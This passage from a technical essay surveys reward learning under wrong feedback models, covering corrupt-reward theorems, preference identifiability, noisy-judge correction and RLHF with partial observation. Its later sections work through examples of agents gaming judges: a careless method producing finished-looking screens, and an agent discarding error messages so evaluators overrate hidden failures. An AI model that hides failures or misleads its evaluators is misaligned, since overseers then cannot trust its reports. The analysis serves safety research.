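The answers bring the agent's probability for diamonds to 0.8, the figure the designer gave the expert, and no higher. If the designer had given the 80% to the fool instead, the same answers would have brought its probability for rocks to 0.8. The agent avoids the false certainty of the planner with the wrong table, but its doubt is permanent. With the success rates used earlier (100% for rocks, 25% for diamonds), trying for a diamond is the better choice only if the agent's probability for diamonds is above 0.8. So this agent gathers rocks forever, although the expert has told it the truth every time.

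More advisers help only if the designer already has a belief about how reliable advisers are in general. Suppose each of ten advisers has, independently, an 80% chance of being reliable, and each has a long and consistent record. Each adviser's vote then multiplies the odds on the answer they give by four. If eight say "diamond" and two say "rock", the odds on diamonds are 4⁶, or about 4,000 to one. If each has only a 50% chance of being reliable, the votes leave the odds unchanged, and a thousand advisers are no better than two. The 4,000-to-one result depends on the designer's beliefs that most advisers are reliable and that their errors are independent. The second belief would be false if the fool had recruited nine friends.

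It would also help if the agent met the advisers on a day when it already knew that the user wanted diamonds. A single "diamond" from the expert would then raise the odds that he is reliable from 1:1 to 9:1. But somebody would first have to tell the agent the true reward in some other way.

### Every world has a mirror image

The tie between the two accounts is an instance of a general theorem in Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of an agent that moves between states by taking actions. The theorem is about corrupt reward MDPs, in which each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward C_s(R(s)), where the corruption function C_s can differ between states. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot's reward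 sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading, so C_s maps every true reward there to 1. In a state with a working sensor, C_s leaves the reward unchanged.

They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy collects than the best policy for that world would have collected. A policy's worst-case regret is its regret in the possible world where that regret is largest. According to the theorem, if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

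The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. If the original has true reward R and corruption C, the mirror world has true reward 1 − R(s) in each state and the corruption function C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror world is then

C′_s(1 − R(s)) = C_s(R(s)),

which is exactly what the agent sees in the original. A policy can respond only to what the agent sees, so it behaves in the same way in both worlds.

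The true rewards of the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so a policy that collects G on average over t steps in the original collects t − G on average in the mirror world. Let the original be the world with the widest gap between M, the highest total any policy can collect, and m, the lowest. The policy's regret there is M − G. The best possible total in the mirror world is t − m, so the policy's regret there is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Since M − m is also the largest regret any policy can have in any of the worlds, the theorem follows.

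Suppose the robot has ten steps to divide between standing in the shower, where the sensor reads 1, and baking cakes, where it reads 0. If the readings are right, the robot loses a point for every step it spends baking. If both are reversed, it loses a point for every step it spends in the shower. A policy can lose at most 10 points. Spending five steps on each loses 5 points in either case, and no plan can guarantee a smaller loss.

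Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues do not find this result surprising, because a class that contains every corruption function does not connect observed reward to true reward. Designers always know something about how the reward can be corrupted. The theorem shows that no learner can work without some assumption about how the reward data arise, but it does not show how much the designer must assume.

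### Bayesian agents in easy worlds

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues then make several assumptions that favour the agent. Some states are safe, meaning the designers have made sure the sensor works there, as they might in the laboratory. At most q of the remaining, risky states have false readings. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. High rewards are also common. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of ½ or more.

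The paper then considers two Bayesian agents, one that maximises the reward it expects to observe and another that maximises the expected true reward, using the readings only as evidence. The second agent is closely related to the direct learning agent, and the paper treats the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues as one approach to building it. For any q of 2 or more, there are classes of worlds meeting all the assumptions in which both agents have a worst-case regret per step that approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, this limit is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

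An example with five rooms shows why. The meters in the rooms read 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and at most two of them are false. The agent that tries to maximize observed reward settles in the room that reads 1. The agent that tries to maximize true reward may settle in the room that reads 0.8 in case the reading of 1 is false, but it has to settle somewhere. Choosing the room that reads 0.2 would be a mistake if all the meters were accurate. For any other choice, there is a possible world in which the chosen room is really worth 0.2 and the room that reads 0.2 is worth 1. Only two meters are false in that world, and high rewards are as common as the assumptions require. The agent has visited every room and will see the same readings however often it returns, so it stays where it is and loses 0.8 per step forever.

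This is a worst-case result and does not imply that such agents usually fail. The agent that aims to maximize true reward makes the best choice on average if the designer's prior over worlds is accurate. If that prior correctly gives the unlucky swap a one in a thousand chance, the expected loss is tiny. But if the prior is wrong, nothing the agent sees can correct it, which is how the agent with two advisers got stuck at 0.8. The 2017 paper concludes that agents which use observed reward as evidence about a true signal are "not fail-safe solutions". It attributes the failure to the agent learning about each state only from readings in that state, and shows that decoupled feedback can make the true reward learnable if few enough states are corrupt.

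### Splitting behaviour into wants and competence

Human behavior is harder to model as feedback than sensor readings, because the agent has to separate what people want from how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and p, the planner, is a function that turns any reward function into a policy. p includes all the person's skill, bias and error. The pair fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person follows.

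The planner plays the part of the feedback model for demonstrations, because it specifies what the person would do under each possible reward. Armstrong and Mindermann write the likelihood as

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. It has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the prior over planners.

They make the learner's task as easy as possible by assuming that it already knows π perfectly and so can predict what the person will do in every state. Even then, every reward function fits, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π. The table lists four planner and reward pairs that fit a user who picks up diamonds.

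| Reward | Planner | What the pair implies about the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Outputs π whatever the reward | Wants nothing and picks up diamonds out of habit |
| 1 for each action the user in fact takes, 0 for others | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Wants only to do exactly what he does |
| −1 for each action the user in fact takes, 0 for others | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Hates everything he does and always chooses the worst |
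| The negative of the reward a sensible observer would infer | The sensible planner, applied to the negative of whatever reward it receives | Hates diamonds and pursues what he hates with ordinary human skill |

All four predict the user's behaviour perfectly, but an agent that maximised the last one would keep diamonds away from him. Further observation cannot distinguish between them, even in new environments. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with the milder ambiguity that remains when the learner knows the person is rational. They also point out that the No Free Lunch theorem also applies here, with the imperfect policy in place of the corrupt reward.

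Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own reward function. Under the second pair in the table, the user's reward function is "do whatever I do", so he can never act badly by that standard. An agent that tampered with his feedback by threatening him into asking for rocks would then count as having given him what he wanted.

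### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Other No Free Lunch theorems generally stop applying once the learner does the same, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this one still holds. They measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

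Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits the user produces his policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The first three pairs in the table consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are close to this minimum. The fourth is the sensible pair plus two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the sensible pair. The result covers only programming languages that can express operations such as negation briefly, because one could design a language in which the sensible pair had the shortest possible code.

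The further claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the first three is a conjecture with informal support. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify the size of each such bias in every situation, which the first three pairs do not. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Slovic and Tversky, who found that participants disagreed about what was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The sensible pair therefore seems to contain a good deal of information that is not in the policy.

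These considerations suggest that the sensible pair is complex. But the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the simplest way of generating the same behaviour, and human behaviour is complex too. The pair contains information that the policy lacks, but this doesn't show that it is more complex. A short program that prints a million digits of the square root of two also contains the rule for the next million, which the printed digits do not, yet it is far shorter than the digits. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might likewise produce it from something like wants and biases, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the sensible pair.

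Even so, the advantage would be small. The rivals are within a few lines of code of the sensible pair, and the usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit. A lead of ten bits would mean odds of about a thousand to one, and a lead of two bits, four to one. No observation of the user would change these odds, so the designer would be relying on a detail of the programming language that defines simplicity.

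Another objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. Any history of the universe fits an empty starting state plus a "law" that lists every event, yet nobody concludes that physicists cannot find the laws of nature. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay to the paper, accepts part of the comparison. Data will never change the relative probability of two physical theories that make identical predictions, but this doesn't matter in practice because physicists could use either. The choice between two reward functions that predict the same behaviour does matter, because the agent will maximise one of them.

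*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a related distinction between ascribing preferences to predict behavior and ascribing them to satisfy people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes how we treat things as having beliefs and desires in order to predict them, and simplicity is a good guide for that purpose. But the simplest account that predicts people well need not be the one an agent should act on to satisfy them.

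People constantly ascribe wants and mistakes to one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be. One such assumption is that people are usually trying to do something sensible. It would exclude the negated reward, and it would be an assumption about the feedback model.

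### Learning people's biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how far a learner can get with a few assumptions of this kind. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects to need two weeks and misses the deadline. If we model the student's errors only as random noise, we cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. They had a neural network learn the planner from demonstrations instead of specifying the bias themselves.

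They assumed throughout that the demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This alone does not rule out the negated reward, so they also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the learner knows the true reward for some of the tasks. Knowing some of the true rewards is like meeting the advisers on a day when the user's wishes are known.

The demonstrators were simulated agents on small grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. One was optimal and five had biases, such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or a weakness for nearby rewards. Each also came in a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve in all. The researchers inferred a reward function from the demonstrations, planned optimally for it, and recorded the share of the maximum true reward that the plan earned.

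| What the learner assumed | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Nothing about competence, but true rewards known for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| No known rewards, but a planner that starts out near-optimal | 86.4% |
| No known rewards and no such start | 2.6% |

The learner in the last row predicted behaviour best. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the learner in the row above. It was also ahead for all five biased demonstrators without noise. But its share of the maximum reward was only 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the reward it inferred had little to do with any of them. This resembles the first pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, in which the planner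 accounts for all the behaviour and the reward is empty.

Learning the bias also had a drawback, because the neural network planned only approximately. The researchers replaced it with an exact calculation that treated the demonstrator as optimal. When the demonstrator was optimal, this earned 98% of the maximum reward, compared with 86% to 89% for the learned planners. It also earned 96% or more for four of the five biased demonstrators, although its assumption was false for them. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. That conclusion holds for the demonstrators without noise. But when Boltzmann noise was added to the optimal demonstrator, which also made the assumption false, the exact calculation earned 9% and the learned planners about 91%.

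These were simulated people with fixed biases and simple tasks, and Shah and colleagues concede that real people probably have different biases for different tasks. Tampering makes their first assumption even less plausible, because a person whom the agent has frightened or deceived is not in an environment similar to the one where the agent learned that person's habits. To get demonstrations with known rewards for that situation, the designer would have to frighten or deceive people on purpose.

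Other work confirms that the result depends on what the designer assumes about people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) does not assume that a person's behaviour is fixed, only that the person is learning and that their average regret falls towards zero. An observer can then infer only which action the person prefers in each state. Stronger assumptions, such as Boltzmann rationality, restore guarantees about the reward. A bias can even help if the reward learner knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their behaviour does not reveal the larger one. An over-optimistic person reveals it by risking the hole and heading for the larger reward.

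### Feedback that is wrong in unknown places

Many designers fall between these extremes, trusting most of the feedback but suspecting that some of it is wrong. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) covers several imperfect sources of comparisons whose total deviation from the true preferences stays under a fixed cap. It derives lower and upper bounds on regret that grow in the same way with that cap. The analysis takes as given the link function, the rule that turns a difference in reward into a probability of preferring one option. The cap and the link function together are already a partial feedback model.

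Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, asks how much feedback a learner needs when the bias is confined to a subset of contexts, such as certain kinds of question. This subset makes up a fraction α of all contexts. Two candidate reward functions differ only there, and choosing the wrong one costs at least γ. In the proof, labels from the subset favour one option with probability ½ + ε under one candidate and ½ − ε under the other, and all other labels are equally likely under both. Each label from the subset therefore carries only a little information, about 8ε² when ε is small, and a learner that comes across n contexts can expect at most nα such labels. Whatever the learner does, its expected loss is at least about

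(γ/4) × exp(−8nαε²).

The loss that Gaikwad's theorem guarantees shrinks exponentially as n grows, so the number of samples needed to bring the loss down to a target η grows only like log(γ/η)/(αε²). Making the biased subset half as common doubles that number. If 1% of contexts are biased, the labels there split 60 to 40, and the target is 1% of γ, the bound comes to about 4,000 contexts. Gaikwad describes the number of samples needed as exponential in the abstract, but the theorem does not show this.

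Gaikwad then adds a flag that marks the biased contexts. The learner needs about log(γ/η)/(2ε²) labels from flagged contexts, or 230 with the same numbers. Only one context in a hundred has a flag, so the learner still has to go through about 23,000 to find 230 flagged ones, and the lower bound applies to a learner with a flag as well. Without the flag, the learner would need labels for all 23,000 contexts and would not know which 230 mattered. A flag that catches only half of the biased contexts doubles the number of contexts the learner must go through.

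The flag works only because the learner knows which way the labels lean under each candidate. Suppose the labels in a flagged context favour option A by 60 to 40. If the learner knows that feedback there is wrong more often than right, it should choose B. If the flag means only that the feedback is unreliable, in one direction or the other, the learner has the same problem as with the two advisers who are each right either 90% or 10% of the time, and no number of labels will show which option is better.

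Gaikwad suggests several ways to build a flag. One is to train two preference models on separate data and mark the contexts where they disagree. This would identify the questions on which the expert and the fool differ, but not which of them is right. To estimate the size of the bias, Gaikwad proposes using comparisons that someone has adjudicated separately, so the designer needs an adjudicator they can trust.

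## How wrong can the feedback model be before the learned reward is wrong?

The feedback model will describe people imperfectly, whether the designer writes it by hand or fits part of it to trusted labels. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone could build a fully accurate one, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They ask which errors make the learned reward wrong.

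Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. The learner needs a behavioural model, a function f that gives the policy f(R) a person would follow if their reward function were R. This is a feedback model for demonstrations. Most methods assume that the person is optimal, or Boltzmann-rational, or has a slight preference for varied behaviour on top of the reward (the "maximal causal entropy" model). The previous section showed that a learner cannot separate reward from planner using behaviour alone. All three assumptions avoid this problem by fixing the planner in advance, but the planner they fix may be wrong.

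### When two reward functions count as the same

A learner does not need to recover the true reward exactly. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence, the weaker of which requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. That is enough for an agent that can find an optimal policy. The stricter standard requires both rewards to rank all policies the same way. Real agents usually find policies that are good but not optimal, so they need something closer to the stricter standard.

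Two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The simplest change is multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

Another is potential shaping. It attaches a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight a person gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Over a whole course of events the additions cancel, leaving

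Σ γᵗ (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀).

This total depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

The remaining change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average. In the example of the expert and the fool, an attempt at a diamond succeeds one time in four. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure averages 0.25 per attempt, as does a reward of 0 for success and ⅓ for failure. As long as the odds stay at one in four, a user who wants diamonds and a user who enjoys failing to find them will behave identically.

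### What stays ambiguous under a correct model

Suppose the behavioural model is right and the learner has seen enough to know the person's policy exactly. Skalse and Abate show that if the policy is Boltzmann-rational, it determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistributing reward between outcomes. Neither changes the ranking of policies, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. If the policy is optimal instead, the learner can tell which actions are best but not how the others compare, so the learned reward has the right optimal policies but usually not the right ranking.

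The ambiguity does matter in a new environment. If a better pickaxe makes every attempt at a diamond succeed, an attempt is worth 1 to the user who wants diamonds and 0 to the one who enjoys failing, and nothing in their earlier behaviour distinguishes them. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for changes in the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes. For any behaviour under the old dynamics, there are two reward functions that explain it equally well but rank policies in opposite, or arbitrarily close to opposite, orders under the new dynamics. The change can be arbitrarily small and need only affect one state. The same result holds for a change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

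### Which errors are harmless

Now let the behavioural model be wrong. The learner assumes f, but the person really behaves according to another function, g. The learner observes the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and adopts some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if every R′ that can arise in this way is equivalent to R*. They add some technical conditions, such as that f must be able to produce every policy g can. If f is unambiguous enough to work when it is correct, it is robust to a different g exactly when

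g(R) = f(t(R))

for some t that turns every reward function into an equivalent one. In other words, the real person must behave as the imagined person would with an equivalent reward.

A learner can have the wrong value for the noise parameter β and still rank policies correctly. Suppose the learner assumes β = 3 but the person is more reliable, with β = 6. The person chooses an action of value Q with probability proportional to exp(6Q), which equals exp(3 × 2Q). A person with β = 3 and all rewards doubled would behave the same way. The learner therefore infers 2R* instead of the true reward R*, and both rank every policy the same.

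| What the learner gets wrong | What it assumes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The noise level β, the same in every state | Boltzmann-rational | The ranking of all policies |
| How often the person errs, though the best action is always the likeliest | Boltzmann-rational | The optimal policies, but not always the ranking |
| Anything at all | Optimal | Neither is guaranteed |
| The discount factor | Any of the three | Neither is guaranteed |
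| The dynamics | Any of the three | Neither is guaranteed |

The second row has the least strict condition. People can be careful in some states and careless in others, as long as they choose the best action in each state more often than any other action. Corrupted feedback breaks this condition, for example when the fool speaks for a user who wants diamonds.

These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. A learner without a guarantee may still succeed with some kinds of people, as Shah and colleagues found when they treated biased demonstrators as optimal.

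### How one percentage point can reverse a preference

An invented example shows how a small error in the dynamics can do serious damage. A user enjoys visiting a dangerous mine where an attempt finds a diamond 25% of the time. A diamond is worth 100 to him, a failed attempt −33, and staying at home 0. An attempt is therefore worth 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 33 = 0.25. With β = 4, he goes to the mine about 73% of the time.

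The learner knows β, the cost of failure and the value of staying at home. It has to infer the value v of a diamond, but it believes that attempts succeed 26% of the time. From the user's choices it correctly works out that an attempt is worth 0.25 to him, so it solves

0.26 × v − 0.74 × 33 = 0.25

and gets v ≈ 94.9 instead of 100. If the agent then plans with the same wrong success rate, it also values an attempt at 0.25 and goes to the mine, as the user would. Its two errors cancel.

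But an agent can measure success rates for itself. Once it learns that the real rate is 25%, its error about the user leads it to value an attempt at 0.25 × 94.9 − 0.75 × 33, or about −1.0, and it keeps the user out of a mine he likes.

The damage is large because the big gain from success and the big loss from failure nearly cancel. If a diamond were worth 5, failure had no penalty and the alternative were a rock worth 1, the same mistake would make the learner value a diamond at about 4.8. An attempt would seem worth 1.2 instead of 1.25, which is still more than the rock, so the agent would still choose it. Knowing that failure has no penalty would protect the designer in this case. However, Skalse and Abate found that general assumptions about the true reward, or about which rewards the learner favours, change their results little.

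Errors about the discount factor are likely in practice. Most methods assume that people discount exponentially, by the same factor at every step, but much behavioural research suggests that people give extra weight to the immediate present, as Alice did when she put off her tedious task until the last day.

### Small changes in behaviour

A learner's model of a person might also be right except for small departures in behaviour that follow no particular pattern. Skalse and Abate show that continuous models, which include the Boltzmann model, are not robust to such departures. For example, if two options have rewards that differ by 0.01 and β = 1, a Boltzmann model has the person choosing the better one 50.25% of the time. If the rewards were reversed, the person would choose that same option 49.75% of the time, so opposite reward functions produce behaviour that differs by only half a percentage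 point.

According to Skalse and Abate, the problem remains even if the learner excludes reward functions close to zero on the assumption that nobody cares about differences of 0.01. Even a person with strong preferences overall may be nearly indifferent in some of their choices, and those choices may matter in the agent's next task.

How serious an error looks also depends on how one measures it. In 2023, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied how sensitive reward inference is to wrong human models, using the ordinary straight-line distance between reward functions. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can mislead, because it puts R far from 1,000 × R, which ranks policies identically, and 0.001 × R close to −0.001 × R, which ranks them in the opposite order. They also point out that many of the earlier results assume a mathematical condition, strong log-concavity, and that Hong and colleagues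 leave open whether it usually holds. Skalse and Abate's own measure removes the three harmless changes before comparing rewards, so it gives 0 for the same ranking and 1 for the opposite one. They prove that a small distance on this measure is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

### Wrong beliefs and missing options

Steinhardt and Evans warned earlier that designers can misjudge much more than how noisy a person's choices are. In one of their examples, someone walks to a cafe that has already closed. A learner that assumes people know everything relevant will conclude that this person wanted a walk rather than a drink. In Skalse and Abate's terms, the learner assumed different dynamics from those the person acted on, in which the cafe was open.

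Steinhardt and Evans also consider a learner that thinks a person could have taken an action that was in fact unavailable. It may conclude that the person strongly wanted to avoid that action. This effect is easy to calculate with the Boltzmann recipe, which compares the chosen option with every option the designer lists. Suppose a user who can only gather rocks or go home gathers rocks three times, but the designer's list also includes gathering diamonds. The user's favourite material is worth 1 to him, the other is worth 0.5, and going home is worth 0. With β = 3 and even prior odds, the results are as follows.

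| Options the learner assumes | P(he prefers rocks) after one choice | After three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks or home (correct) | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Rocks, diamonds or home | 0.82 | 0.99 |

With the correct list, his choices give little evidence about whether he values diamonds, because most people would rather gather something than go home. With the wrong list, the learner counts each choice as a rejection of diamonds, and more observations make it more confident in this mistake. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied errors of this kind in 2020 and, according to Skalse and Abate, showed that some are catastrophic. Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology in 2021 and confirmed by experiment that a wrong behavioural model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. They also found that reducing the error in the model reduced the error in the reward, a more encouraging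 result than the worst-case theorems.

### Treating noise as expert judgment

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a learner greatly underestimates the noise in its feedback. The system learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings, and the moments at which a supervisor stops the agent. It uses a separate model for each and combines the four types of feedback by an approximate form of Bayes' rule. Simulated people supplied the feedback, which in the grid worlds consisted of 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stop signals and one demonstration.

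In Baur and colleagues' tests, the learner assumed β = 5 for comparisons when the real value was 0.01, and β = 10 for demonstrations when the real value was 0.1. The ratings contained random noise that the learner did not account for, and the supervisor was much slower to stop the agent than the learner assumed. The table gives results from one grid world, averaged over ten runs. A score of 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour. With all four types of feedback and no corruption, the learner scored 100.

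| Corrupted feedback | That type alone, uncorrupted | That type alone, corrupted | All four types, only this one corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 | 47 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 | 15 | 38 |
| Ratings | 41 | 30 | 100 |
| Stops | 84 | 29 | 100 |

Corrupting all four types at once gave a score of 43, about as bad as corrupting the demonstration alone. Standard errors reached about 14 points, but a second grid world showed the same pattern, and corrupted demonstrations lowered the combined score there to 50.

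These results are consistent with the theorem that a wrong β is harmless, because the theorem assumes that the learner knows the person's policy exactly. If two attempts differ by 1 in average reward per step, a person with β = 0.01 prefers the better one 50.25% of the time, while the learner's model predicts 99.3%. With unlimited comparisons, the learner would still detect this slight preference and infer a tiny difference in the right direction. But it would need about 40,000 comparisons of the same pair for the preference to be even as large as the typical chance variation. With 64, it interprets the person's nearly random choices as those of a near-perfect expert.

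The theorem also covers only one source of feedback. When there are several, the β of each determines how much its evidence counts relative to the others. Rescaling every reward can compensate for an error in one β, but not for different errors in two. This may be why a single bad demonstration outweighed hundreds of honest answers. The learner treated every step in the demonstration as the choice of a near-perfect expert.

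The scores do not show how much of the loss came from the wrong model, because Baur and colleagues did not report how a learner with the correct noise levels would have done on the same noisy data, which contain little information for any learner. The noise was also mostly random, and they leave the systematic biases of real people to future work.

### Correcting noise at a known rate

If a designer knows how often feedback is wrong, they can often correct for it. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A vision-language model looked at the final screenshot and judged whether the agent had completed the task. They measured the judge's error rates on a separate set of tasks with true labels. Let a be the share of successes that the judge rejects and b the share of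 failures that it accepts. If its verdict r is 1 for "completed" and 0 otherwise, the corrected reward is

(r − b) / (1 − a − b).

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, for example, the agent earns about 1.29 when the judge accepts and −0.14 when it rejects. A successful attempt then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1 on average, and a failed one earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0, which are the true rewards. The formula requires a + b to be less than 1, which means the judge must do better than chance.

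On a benchmark of tasks on Apple computers, the agent succeeded 8.4% of the time before this training, 14.9% after training on the raw verdicts and 20.3% after training on the corrected ones. Averaged over the three operating systems, correcting the verdicts raised the success rate by 5.1 percentage points.

This gain probably comes from how training behaves with limited data. The average raw verdict for an attempt is b + (1 − a − b) × the true reward, so it rises and falls with the true reward. Sumyk and Kosovan note that shifting and rescaling the reward does not affect this type of training in expectation. A single pair of error rates should therefore do about as little harm to the ranking of policies as a wrong β does.

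The correction matters more when error rates differ between examples, because the raw verdicts can then favour the wrong answer. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that error rates in human preference data do differ in this way. If a user asks to move a meeting to 10 a.m. and a reply moves it to 2 p.m., almost everyone will mark that reply as worse. If one reply offers practical help and another offers sympathy, people will disagree.

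Pan and colleagues therefore estimate a separate pair of error rates for each example. Their method generally cannot identify these rates from noisy feedback alone, so it also needs a small set of clean labels. It corrects the noisy labels with a formula like the one above and adjusts the estimated rates until the corrected labels resemble the clean ones on similar examples. Pan and colleagues prove that the resulting training objective is unbiased if the estimated rates are right and the two rates for each example add up to less than 1.

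### Errors that depend on what the agent does

Both methods treat the error rate as a fixed property of the judge or of the example. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that it may change, because an agent that improves during training will reach screens unlike those on which they measured the judge. The change may also be systematic, because training selects whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour the judge scores well by mistake.

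Suppose an agent has two ways of doing a task. The careful method succeeds 60% of the time, and the judge errs at its usual rates, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. The careless method succeeds only 20% of the time but always leaves a screen that looks finished, so the judge accepts every success and half of the failures.

| Method | True success rate | Average raw verdict | Average corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
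| Careful | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Careless | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The correction gives the right value for the careful method, but it rates the careless one even higher than the raw verdicts do. Training on either signal would favour the careless method. A wrong β doesn't change the order of the two methods because it distorts both in the same way, but here the distortion depends on which method the agent chooses.

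The designer could fix this by measuring the judge again on the careless method's screens. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, the formula gives (0.60 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2, which is correct. But the designer can collect the labels for this only after the agent starts producing such screens, and must collect new ones each time the agent learns another way to mislead the judge. A human judge who sees only part of what the agent did can be misled in the same way.

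## What happens when people judge on evidence the agent has shaped?

Standard RLHF assumes that a person comparing two attempts has seen everything that happened in each. In practice, someone judging a software agent may see only a log or a final message, and the agent's actions affect what appears there. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what an agent learns under these conditions.

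They model the evaluator as Boltzmann-rational about a belief. The evaluator sees an observation o, such as a log, and assigns a probability B(s | o) to each course of events s that could have produced it. If G(s) is the true return, meaning the total true reward of s, the evaluator's estimate for the log is

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s),

and the evaluator prefers o to o′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(V(o) − V(o′)))). Standard RLHF uses the same formula with G(s) in place of V(o), so it mistakes the evaluator's estimate for the true return. If each course of events always produces the same log, unlimited comparisons lead it to learn exactly V, up to a constant that makes no difference.

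A direct learning agent with the same feedback model would have the same problem. As long as its candidate rewards include one that matches V, that candidate predicts every comparison perfectly, so the agent can never tell from the data that its feedback model is wrong.

### The hidden error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. It can run the CUDA installation normally, which logs any error, or add a command that discards error messages. Successful installations appear in the log either way. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures slightly more than visible ones.

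Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, a hidden failure carries an extra 1-point penalty, and an evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped early or hid a failure.

| What happened after the drivers were installed | What the log says about CUDA | True return | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Error | −4 | −4 |
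| CUDA failed, error discarded | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

Discarding the error makes a failure worse but raises people's estimate of it from −4 to −2. Averaged over success and failure, the plan that logs errors is worth 3.5, which is also what people estimate. The plan that discards them is worth only 3, but people estimate it at 4.5, so RLHF selects it.

This evaluator is already quite suspicious. Hiding a failure stops benefiting the agent only when the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6, and more suspicion doesn't always help. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent ought to stop after the drivers. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure rates stopping at −4.4 and an attempt with logged errors at −2.5, so the agent attempts the installation, which will probably fail, to show that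 it isn't hiding anything.

At that success rate, no degree of suspicion makes the agent stop. If the agent discards errors, a failed attempt produces the same log as stopping and a successful one produces a better log, so trying always looks better than stopping.

Lang and colleagues note that the evaluator's estimate would match the truth if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly. It could then judge the policy correctly without looking at the log. If the evaluator's belief is fixed, it becomes outdated as training changes the agent. Once the agent in the example always attempts the installation and discards errors, silence always means failure, but the evaluator still thinks it means failure only half the time.

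### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

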